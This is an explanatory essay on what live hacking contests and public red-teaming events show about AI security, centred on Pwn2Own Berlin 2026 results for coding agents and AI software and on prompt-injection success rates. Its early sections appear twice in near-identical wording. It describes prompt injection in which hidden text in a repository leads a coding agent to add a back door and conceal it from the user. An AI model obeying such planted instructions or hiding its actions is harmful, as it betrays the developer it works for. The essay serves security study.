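# Live hacking competitions and public red-teaming events as evidence about AI security

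## What are these events, and what could their results be evidence of?

At live hacking competitions and public red-teaming events, held in conference halls or online, organisers invite outsiders to break a product and reward those who succeed. The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. For years the products were browsers, phones and operating systems. They now include cars, chatbots, the software that runs AI models, and coding agents, AI products that read and write code and run commands on a user's computer.

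Public reports of these events usually give totals. In May 2026, contestants in Berlin demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successful attacks on 13 AI models. The first total counts flaws and the second counts successful attacks, and neither is the probability that someone's computer will be harmed. The conclusions these totals can support depend on what the rules let participants try, what counted as a win, and how hard participants tried.

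### Some vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what a product's maker meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for taking advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not fixed. Browser makers expect to miss some flaws, so they run the browser's risky parts in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code from affecting the rest of the machine. An attacker then needs an exploit chain, which uses one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to get that code out.

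Whether a flaw matters depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. A thief who has stolen a laptop may be able to break into it quickly, even if a stranger on the same network could not.

Language models are also open to two kinds of attack that require no programming error. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a web page, against its user's wishes. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its glossary (2025), but calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for attacks by the system's own user.

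### The four kinds of event

At an exploit contest, security researchers, alone or in teams, must take control of a real, named product live, using flaws unknown to its maker. The product has the latest patches installed, and the researchers arrive with their exploits already written. The best-known contest is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying flaws. Under the contest's 2026 rules, an entry succeeds if it runs code of the contestant's choosing on the target, and the organiser alone decides whether it has succeeded.

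At a public red-teaming event, many people try to make an AI system misbehave and submit their successes for judging. The attackers need no special skill, and some have never attacked anything before. They mostly type into a chat window. The organisers define success separately for each task. One challenge at a 2023 event asked participants to get a model to claim a harmful qualification, such as being a licensed therapist (*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the organisers' slides). People usually judge the submissions. At the 2024 follow-up, judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

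Online competitions run the same activity on a website for weeks and offer cash prizes, which makes them larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The targets are often agents, meaning models that can act through software tools as well as talk. An attempt typically succeeds if the agent takes a particular harmful action. Software does most of the judging because there are too many transcripts for people to read. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a second automated judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on how well it met criteria such as hiding the attack from the user.

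In robot and vehicle hacking contests, the attackers are again mostly security researchers, but they attack motorised machines instead of laptops. At Pwn2Own, the organiser judges cars as it judges software. In 2019, the organiser and Tesla gave a Model 3 to two researchers who had exploited the car's infotainment system, the computer behind the dashboard screen (Gorenc, 2020, *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*). Controlling that system does not show that an attacker can steer or brake the car. That depends on how the system is separated from the car's other computers, which a contest may or may not test.

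In all four, the AI product or the machine is the target. Other contests measure how well AI can hack. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, draws this distinction when he contrasts his contest's new AI categories with earlier hackathons that used AI to find flaws in other things. One event can involve both. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, a history of the contest, lists a 2023 team that used ChatGPT while attacking an industrial server product. That entry is evidence about the server's security, and perhaps about ChatGPT's usefulness to attackers, but not about whether ChatGPT itself is secure.

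### Where they came from

Pwn2Own began in 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. "Pwn" is hacker slang for compromise, and "own" refers to the prize, since whoever broke into the contest's Mac laptop got to keep it (Inside Science, *10 Years of Pwnage*, 2017). Dino Dai Zovi found a flaw in Apple's QuickTime media software, and a colleague on site, Shane Macaulay, used it to take over a MacBook Pro on April 20. Apple had fixed the flaw by May 2 (Vaas, *Apple Fixes QuickTime Hole*, 2007).

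The public red-teaming events grew out of DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention, and its "villages", areas that volunteers devote to one subject each. One of them, the BioHacking Village, had persuaded wary makers of medical devices to let hackers test their products. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, this was the model for a similar exercise with AI. Participants in the medical device lab got access to the equipment and looked for whatever they could find. The AI Village instead chose set challenges worth points, partly because beginners could then pick their own level. Set challenges make entries easier to grade against one another, but they are less likely than a free search to turn up flaws that no organiser thought of.

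After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted thousands of examples of its misbehaviour online, and AI companies that had been somewhat interested in a public test no longer were. The organisers gave up in January 2023, then revived the plan after a trial with 30 college students and support from the White House. That August, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

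### One repository, two kinds of flaw

Suppose a developer downloads a repository, which is a folder holding a software project and its history, from a stranger who has booby-trapped it. The developer then asks a coding agent to fix a bug in it. This can go wrong in at least two quite different ways.

In one, a comment or configuration file contains text meant for the model, which treats it as an instruction and adds a back door to the developer's code. The agent had permission to edit those files, so the ordinary software has worked as designed, and the flaw is in the model's behaviour. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this flaw is so hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection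 because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between the user's request and a stranger's comment. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

In the other, the repository contains a file that the agent's own program mishandles on opening, so the stranger's code runs. This can happen without the model reading the file. It is a traditional software vulnerability, and a patch can remove it.

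Mixed cases, in which both the model and the software around it fail, are common enough to matter. An injected model may try to run a dangerous command, which a sandbox or a request for the user's permission should stop. If that barrier fails, the attack works through the model's misbehaviour, but the flaw a programmer can repair is in the barrier. David C recommends putting the main safeguards in conventional software that limits what the system can do, regardless of the model's output.

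The same repository can therefore win at one event and earn nothing at another. Pwn2Own's 2026 category for coding agents requires code that runs outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions, and it excludes jailbreaks and other model outputs that don't cross that boundary. A back door that the agent writes into a file it may edit would probably earn nothing. Dziemian and colleagues, whose coding scenarios placed models in simulated projects, counted such a back door as a success if the agent's final message concealed it. However, their set-up could not reveal a flaw in how a commercial agent handles files. CSET argues that prompt-based testing and traditional security testing cannot substitute for each other because they assess different things.

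The two kinds of flaw also differ in how reliably they reappear. A software flaw normally remains until someone patches it, even if the exploit sometimes fails, whereas a model's output varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had originally beaten. Against models from the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to break, the replayed attacks succeeded at least half the time.

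### Four claims and what each one needs

The weakest claim a result can support is that a system has a certain kind of flaw. One successful attack is enough, provided that the system is the one people actually use, in a stated version and configuration, and the judge is right that the attack worked. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, it also helps to know whether the attack works a second time. The 2024 DEF CON event went further and required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

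A frequency claim is a claim about how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues count every try of an attack against a model, whether or not the participant then asked for a verdict. That gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. If only the 67,634 tries that participants formally submitted for judging are counted, the same 8,648 successes give a rate of 12.8%.

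A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of a break-in over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5%, the lowest rate for any model in that competition, 100 attempts give a 39% chance and 1,000 give more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a 0.5% success rate should not deter an attacker who can easily retry.

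A competition's results also depend on who entered and what they chose to try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish, as statisticians do, between an estimate, which is the number observed, and an estimand, which is the quantity in the wider population that it is meant to estimate. They argue that for attack success rates, the threat model has to define the estimand by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and under what conditions they work. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole preceding conversation and know the exact action required, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. I accept this only in part. The extra information helps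 attackers, but the rates average over all entrants, including novices, and a skilled attacker could well beat the average.

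## What are these events, and what could their results be evidence of?

Organisers of live hacking competitions and public red-teaming events invite outsiders to break a product, in a conference hall or online, and reward those who succeed. The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. For years the products were browsers, phones and operating systems. They now also include cars, chatbots, the software that runs AI models, and coding agents, which are AI products that read and write code and run commands on a user's computer.

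The results tend to reach the public as totals. In May 2026, contestants in Berlin demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,648 successful attacks on 13 AI models. The first total counts flaws and the second counts successful attacks, and neither is the probability that someone's computer will be harmed. The conclusions they can support depend on what the rules let people try, what counted as a win, and how hard people tried.

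### Some vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what a product's maker meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for taking advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Browser makers expect some flaws to remain, so they run the risky parts of the browser in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop a program from affecting the rest of the machine. An attacker then needs an exploit chain, in which one flaw runs code inside the sandbox and another lets that code escape.

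Whether a flaw matters depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. A thief with physical access to a laptop may quickly break into it even if a stranger on the same network could not.

Language models are also open to two kinds of attack that don't require a programming error. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce what its maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. The system follows them against its user's wishes, which makes the user the victim rather than the attacker. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes much the same distinction, but it calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for attacks by the system's own user.

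### The four kinds of event

At exploit contests, of which Pwn2Own is the best known, security researchers working alone or in teams must take control of a real, up-to-date product live, using flaws unknown to its maker. They prepare their exploits in advance. The Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying flaws, runs Pwn2Own. The initiative's 2026 rules require an entry to run code of the contestant's choosing on a fully patched target, and the organiser alone decides whether an entry has succeeded.

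At a public red-teaming event, many people try to make an AI system misbehave and submit their successes for judging. The attackers have varied backgrounds, and some are beginners. They mostly type into a chat window. The organisers define success separately for each task. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the organisers' slides on a 2023 event, describes one challenge that asked participants to get a model to claim a harmful qualification, such as being a licensed therapist. People often judge the submissions. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that judges at the 2024 follow-up worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand.

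Online prize competitions move the same activity to a website and offer cash prizes, which makes it much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that year in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The targets are often agents, which are models that use software tools as well as talk. An attempt typically succeeds if the agent takes a particular harmful action, and software can judge the attempts when there are too many transcripts for people to read. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a second automated judge scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final reply met criteria such as hiding the attack from the user.

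Robot and vehicle hacking contests target machines that move, rather than laptops. The attackers are again mostly security researchers, and at Pwn2Own the organiser judges attacks on cars as it judges attacks on software. In 2019, the organiser and Tesla gave a Model 3 to two researchers who had exploited the car's infotainment system, the computer behind the dashboard screen (Gorenc, 2020, *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*). Controlling the screen does not show that an attacker can steer or brake. That depends on what separates the infotainment system from the car's other computers, which a contest may or may not test.

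In all four, the AI product or the machine is the target. Other contests measure how well AI can hack, which is a different question. Childs (2026) draws this distinction in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, contrasting the contest's AI categories with earlier hackathons that used AI to develop attacks. One event can involve both. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, a history of the contest, lists a 2023 team that used ChatGPT while attacking an industrial server product. That entry is evidence about the server, and perhaps about ChatGPT's usefulness to attackers, but not about ChatGPT's own security.

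### Where they came from

Pwn2Own began in 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. "Pwn" is hacker slang for compromise, and the rest of the name refers to the prize, since whoever broke into the Mac laptop got to own it (Inside Science, *10 Years of Pwnage*, 2017). Dino Dai Zovi found a flaw in Apple's QuickTime media software, and Shane Macaulay, a developer on site, used it to take over a MacBook Pro on April 20. Apple had fixed the flaw by May 2 (Vaas, *Apple Fixes QuickTime Hole*, 2007).

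The public red-teaming events grew out of DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention, and its "villages", areas devoted to one subject each. One of them, the BioHacking Village, had persuaded wary medical device makers to let hackers test their products. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organisers of the AI exercise borrowed from that example. Participants in the medical device lab got access to the equipment and looked for whatever they could find. AI Village instead offered set challenges worth points, which let people pick their own level of difficulty. Set challenges make entries easier to compare, but they mainly find problems that somebody had already thought to ask for, and can miss flaws that a free search might turn up.

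After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted thousands of examples of its misbehaviour online, and the AI companies that had shown some interest in a public test lost that interest. The organisers decided to cancel the test in January 2023, then revived it after a trial with college students and support from the White House. That August, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

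### One repository, two kinds of flaw

Suppose a developer downloads a repository, a folder holding a software project and its history, from a stranger who has booby-trapped it. The developer then asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the project. This can go wrong in at least two quite different ways.

In one case, a comment or configuration file contains text meant for the model. The model treats it as an instruction and adds a back door to the developer's code. All the ordinary software has worked as designed, because the agent had permission to edit those files. The flaw is in the model's behaviour. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this flaw is so hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can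 prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between the user's request and a stranger's comment. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

In the other case, the repository contains a file that the agent's own program mishandles when opening it, which lets the stranger's code run. This can happen even if the model never reads the file. It is a traditional software vulnerability, and a patch can remove it.

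The two can also combine. A prompt-injected model may try to run a dangerous command, which a sandbox or a request for the user's permission ought to stop. If that barrier fails, the attack has come through the model's misbehaviour, but the flaw that a programmer can repair is in the barrier. David C recommends concentrating safeguards there, in conventional software that limits what the system can do regardless of the model's output.

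The same repository can therefore win at one event and earn nothing at another. Pwn2Own's 2026 category for coding agents requires entrants to run code outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions, and it excludes jailbreaks and other model outputs that don't cross that boundary. A back door that the agent writes into a file it may edit would probably earn nothing there. Dziemian and colleagues would count that back door as a success if the agent's final message concealed it. However, their coding scenarios placed models in simulated working environments, so they could not have revealed a flaw in how a commercial agent handles files. CSET says more generally that prompt-based testing and traditional security testing cannot replace each other because they assess different things.

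Software flaws also reappear more reliably than model flaws. A software flaw normally remains until somebody patches it, even if the exploit sometimes fails, whereas a model's output varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had originally beaten. The replays worked at least half the time against the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to break.

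### Four claims and what each one needs

The easiest claim to support is that a system has a particular kind of flaw. One successful attack is enough, provided that it was run on the system people actually use, in a stated version and configuration, and that the judge was right that it worked. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, it also helps to know whether the attack works again. The 2024 DEF CON event required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

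A frequency claim is a claim about how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, successful attacks divided by attempts, which depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues count every try of an attack against a model, whether or not the participant then submitted it for judging. By that count, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. If only the 67,634 attacks formally submitted for judging count as attempts, the same 8,648 successes give a rate of 12.8%.

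A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of a break-in if the attacker tries many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5%, the lowest rate for any model in that competition, the chance is 39% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a 0.5% rate may not deter an attacker who can retry easily.

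Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number observed, and an estimand, the quantity in the wider population that the estimate is meant to measure. For attack success rates, they argue, the threat model has to define the estimand by stating what counts as success, how the harmful goals under test are distributed, and under what conditions the attackers work. A competition samples what its entrants chose to try. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole preceding conversation and know the exact action required, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and not as real-world attack frequencies. This seems right as far as the attackers' information is concerned, but not their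 skill, because the rates average over all entrants, including novices, and a practised attacker could well beat the average.

To claim that one system is safer than another, a study needs two such rates, obtained with equal effort. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for the comparison. First, the underlying quantities must be comparable. A study that reports the best of many tries for one system and a single try for another makes an error similar to comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Second, the measurements must be valid, which they are not if, for example, the automated judge misclassifies one model's style of refusal as compliance.

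Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and randomised which one each participant saw first, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. However, three models could not process images and skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst performer with an overall attack success rate of 8.5%, had its worst result in those scenarios, at 16.2%. It would still have come last without them, but by a smaller margin. The gap between 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% probably reflects a real difference between the models, but I would not conclude much from a gap of half a point.

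The claim that no serious flaw remains is the hardest to support, because failed attacks are informative only in proportion to the effort behind them. If *n* independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so 10,000 failures put it under about 0.03%. But that bound applies only to similar attempts by similar people. Schneier (1998) asked in *Crypto-Gram* whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest provide 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things.

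The first Pwn2Own is a good example. The Register (2007) reported that Dragos Ruiu, the conference's organiser, conceded afterwards that he may have misjudged the appeal of a free MacBook, and that it took a cash prize to bring out the flaw. Dai Zovi said that money was not necessarily the object and that he had hoped to prove a point about Macs. Whatever his motive, if the contest had closed before he took an interest, the laptop would have remained unbroken despite having the same flaw.

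## What does a successful exploit at Pwn2Own prove about an AI product?

At Pwn2Own, the organiser watches each exploit run and then takes a copy of it, so a win leaves little doubt that a flaw exists. How much the flaw matters, and to whom, is less obvious and has to be worked out mostly from the contest rules. The rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin, which had 13 AI products on its target list, are the best to study because the organiser also published the outcome of every entry.

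### From registration to a win

The Zero Day Initiative required contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin to register at least a week ahead for a named product, and told them which version and configuration they would face. Contestants wrote their exploits in advance, so an update before the contest could break them. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, is a poor target because its developers change it so often that a team may spend weeks on an exploit that fails against the latest version.

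If several contestants chose the same product, a random draw set their order. Under the rules, the contest for a product ended with the first success, but the organiser offered further rounds for less money, as Childs recorded in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The first contestant to break a tool called Megatron Bridge earned $20,000, and the second, Yoseop Kim, earned $10,000. Each flaw could count for only one win, so if two teams brought the same one, the draw decided which team got the credit.

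Each contestant had three ten-minute attempts and needed only one success, so a winning exploit did not have to be very reliable. If an exploit works one time in three, and the attempts are independent, the contestant succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%. A criminal using the same exploit would fail two times in three, and a failed attack can crash the program or alert its user.

The bar for severity was much higher, because contestants had to run their own code on the target. That meant getting past any sandbox, any login, and the memory protections that operating systems use to stop data from running as code. This is a serious result, since someone who can run code on a machine can usually read its files and install more software. But an attack that crashed an AI database, or copied its contents without running any code, would have earned nothing in Berlin. A product can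 therefore have flaws that matter a great deal to its users but that no contestant could have won with.

The products ran in their default configurations. This is sensible because many people never change the defaults, so a successful exploit applies directly to them. It applies less directly to a company that has tightened the settings or a developer who has loosened them.

After a successful demonstration, the contestant immediately gave the organiser the working exploit and a white paper listing the flaws, the order in which the exploit used them and any preconditions. The organiser passed these to the maker. Makers then have 90 days to release a fix before the Zero Day Initiative publishes the flaw, according to *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026). On the day itself, outsiders usually learn only which product was exploited and the general class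 of flaw, and have to trust the organiser about the rest.

A winning flaw also had to be new. If the maker or the organiser could show that it already knew of the flaw, or an earlier contestant had used it, the organiser recorded a collision and could pay a reduced prize. Because the exploit still worked, a collision shows just as well as a win that the current version of a product is open to attack. It is arguably more worrying when the maker already knew, because users were exposed to a flaw that the maker could have been fixing.

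Each target was also worth points, roughly one for every $10,000 of prize money, and the contestant with the most points became "Master of Pwn". A full collision earned about half the points. A win in a later round earned less money but usually the full points. The points rank the hackers and are weak evidence about the products. In the results Childs published, the winning team, DEVCORE, earned all of its 50.5 points on Microsoft products.

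### The special rules for coding agents

Contestants attacked most of the AI products from a laptop on the contest network, as an intruder might attack a server. This would make little sense for a coding agent, which runs on the developer's own machine, so an attacker has to get the developer to bring in the malicious content. The Zero Day Initiative therefore required each coding-agent entry to work through something the contestant controlled, such as a repository, web page or media file, that the agent would encounter during a common task. The booby-trapped repository described earlier is a typical example.

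For other products, an entry could not require any user action beyond the one that launched it. The organiser relaxed this rule for coding agents because using one consists of opening projects, making requests and approving steps. It allowed several interactions and agreed with each contestant at registration which ones were acceptable. This is reasonable, but the published results don't distinguish an attack that needs one ordinary request from one that needs three approvals, which is much less dangerous.

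The agent's sandbox and permission requests stayed on. Besides jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, several kinds of attack earned nothing:

- attacks that needed the user to have switched the permission requests off
- attacks through add-ons from third parties that did not come with the agent
- attacks that relied on shortcuts or stored passwords already set up on the machine to get around a permission request
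- misleading screen displays, unless they concerned the permission requests
- any use of the agent's intended functions.

The exclusion of jailbreaks follows from the contest's purpose, since a user who talks a model into writing something offensive gains no new access to a computer. The Berlin wording still left room for some attacks that used the model's behaviour. If hidden instructions had led a model to help an attacker out of the sandbox, the attack would have crossed a boundary, and the entry could presumably have counted provided it also exploited a flaw in the agent. The exclusion of "intended functions" is harder to apply, because security researchers and makers often disagree about whether a dangerous behaviour is a flaw or a feature. In this contest, the organiser alone decided which it was.

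### The results in Berlin

The Zero Day Initiative announced Pwn2Own's first AI category in February 2025, for the first Berlin event. That year's findings included a critical memory flaw in Redis, a widely used database, and a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let an attacker gain unauthorized privileges. The toolkit gives containers (isolated packages of software) access to Nvidia's processors. It was a target again in 2026, and contestants exploited it twice more.

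The 2026 list had four groups of AI products. One was AI databases, which let a model look up passages related to a question. Another was "local inference" programs, which run models on the user's own hardware or, in the case of LiteLLM, pass requests to models. A third group contained only Nvidia products, including Megatron Bridge, which converts models between file formats. The fourth was coding agents, included for the first time according to Infosecurity Magazine. The table lists all 27 entries against AI products from Childs's three daily results pages.

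| Product | Day | Contestant | Result | Class of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma (database) | 1 | Out Of Bounds | Success | Integer overflow and race condition |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | Park Jae Min | Failure | – |
| Claude Code | 1 | Viettel Cyber Security | Collision | Not stated |
| Claude Code (listed as "Claude Desktop") | 2 | Summoning Team | Collision | Not stated |
| Claude Code | 3 | Compass Security | Collision | Not stated |
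| Claude Code | 3 | Out Of Bounds | Collision | Not stated |
| Codex | 1 | Viettel Cyber Security | Failure | – |
| Codex | 1 | Compass Security | Success | Mishandled control characters |
| Codex | 1 | Doyensec | Collision | Not stated |
| Codex | 2 | Summoning Team | Success | Not stated |
| Codex | 3 | Ikotas Labs | Success | External control of settings |
| Cursor | 2 | Viettel Cyber Security | Success | Not stated |
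| Cursor | 2 | Compass Security | Success | Not stated |
| LiteLLM | 1 | k3vg3n | Success | Three flaws, including request forgery and code injection |
| LiteLLM | 1 | Ikotas Labs | Collision | Not stated |
| LiteLLM | 2 | Out Of Bounds | Part collision | Not stated |
| LM Studio | 1 | STARLabs | Success | Five flaws, including request forgery and code injection |
| LM Studio | 1 | Qrious Secure | Withdrawal | – |
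| LM Studio | 2 | OtterSec | Success | Code injection |
| Ollama | 2 | Out Of Bounds | Part collision | Not stated |
| Container Toolkit | 1 | IBM X-Force | Success | One flaw, class not stated |
| Container Toolkit | 1 | Interrupt Labs | Failure | – |
| Container Toolkit | 2 | 0xDACA and Noam Trobishi | Success | Use of memory after its release |
| Megatron Bridge | 1 | Ikotas Labs | Success | Overly permissive allow list |
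| Megatron Bridge | 1 | Yoseop Kim | Success | Outside input selects which code runs |
| Megatron Bridge | 1 | Out Of Bounds | Success | Path traversal |
| Megatron Bridge | 2 | STARLabs | Collision | Not stated |

Fourteen entries succeeded with new flaws alone, and two more with both new and known ones. Of the other 11, seven were collisions, three failed and one was withdrawn. Childs also gives the number of new flaws in each successful entry against the browsers, operating systems and other conventional products. Those add up to 21, which leaves 26 of the event's 47 zero-days for the AI products.

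None of the classes in the last column has much to do with AI. In request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. In path traversal, a file name leads a program outside the folder it should stay in. Programmers were making the mistakes that allow these attacks long before language models existed. The contest mostly found ordinary flaws in new software built around a model.

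The same result at Pwn2Own can mean different risks for different products. Trend Micro points out that many copies of Ollama and Chroma are reachable from the internet, so an attacker could try an exploit against them directly. Many of those copies are already open to anyone without an exploit, but breaking in as the contestants did could also give the attacker control of the computer they run on. To use a flaw in the Container Toolkit, an attacker would first need some access to a container. LM Studio usually runs on a personal computer and is seldom reachable from the internet. A security team would therefore want to patch some of these products before others, even if the organiser records a success against all four.

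### New flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The daily pages show that contestants used new flaws to break Codex three times and Cursor twice, but never Claude Code, which resolves a disagreement among later accounts. All four entries against Claude Code worked on stage, but they were all collisions. The results list one of them as an attack on "Claude Desktop", which was not a target in the rules. Trend Micro counts four teams that attacked Claude Code, so it evidently includes this entry.

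Some of the press got the details wrong. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One* (2026) credits Doyensec with a $40,000 win against Codex, whereas Childs lists a collision that paid $10,000. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) gives the correct total of three Codex wins, but it counts Doyensec's collision and leaves out a real win by Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team on the second day. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) names only the two Claude Code collisions of the final day.

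A later article by the organiser, Trend Micro, also differs from Childs's daily page. It credits STARLabs with one of the Cursor wins, which Childs attributes to Compass Security. The daily page is probably right, since Childs wrote it during the event and listed each winner beside a prize. Both sources count two Cursor wins. Trend Micro also mentions only two Claude Code entries that collided with flaws found earlier in the same competition. There could still have been four collisions if the other two involved flaws known before the competition began. According to Childs, the maker already knew about the flaw in the first of them.

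The counts of three, two and none don't rank the products by safety. Trend Micro partly attributes the collisions to the luck of the draw, which could explain the two that hit earlier contestants' flaws. It can't explain the first, because no other Claude Code entry came before it. More importantly, whether an entry collides depends on which flaws the maker has already heard about, so it doesn't measure how easily the product breaks. Suppose two agents have the same ten flaws, and one maker has received reports of all ten but fixed none, while the other has never heard of any. At Pwn2Own the first agent would suffer only collisions and the second only wins, though an attacker would find them equally easy to break into.

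Collisions can also hint at how many easily found flaws there are. If independent teams keep finding the same ones, there may be fairly few. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Five of the 11 entries against coding agents were full collisions, compared with two of the 16 against the other AI products. These numbers are far too small for a proper estimate, though, and teams that search in the same way will find the same flaws however many others exist.

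At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, contestants broke nine of the 13 products in the AI categories on stage, eight of them with at least one new flaw. The one attempt on Oracle's database failed, and nobody tried the database extension Postgres pgvector, the inference program Llama.cpp or Nvidia's Dynamo. Daily Security Review's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes with $1.3M in Zero-Day Prizes* (2026) therefore wrongly reported successful compromises across all AI category targets. The three products that nobody attempted may still be as weak as the rest. The organiser had more submissions than it could admit, so somebody could have had a working exploit for one of them but no slot in which to show it.

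### Why the coding agents broke

Trend Micro traces the problems in all three coding agents to similar causes. The agents rely on common developer tools that can do more than is now safe, and they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

Over decades, programmers have added conveniences to their tools. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to a project, can run scripts automatically at certain moments, and many other tools take instructions from settings files inside a project folder. These features do little harm when a developer wrote the project or has at least looked through it. But a coding agent may use the same tools on a stranger's folder before anyone has checked it, and then a file that the developer thinks of as something to read can control what the computer runs.

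One of the Berlin flaws fits this description. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), the advisory on Ikotas Labs' win, reports that Codex did not properly check the settings in configuration files. If the user opened a malicious folder, the attacker's code could run with the user's permissions. This was an ordinary software flaw, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

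Permission requests are a harder problem. An agent might ask a developer whether they trust a folder. The developer knows the folder's name and perhaps where it came from, but not what its settings will make the tools do, and finding out could take longer than the task they wanted help with. So they will often click yes. A maker could fairly object that people who run a stranger's software after seeing a warning have accepted the consequences. This is a decent argument for a downloaded program, but a weaker one for a project folder, because most people don't expect that opening a folder to look for a bug will run what is inside it.

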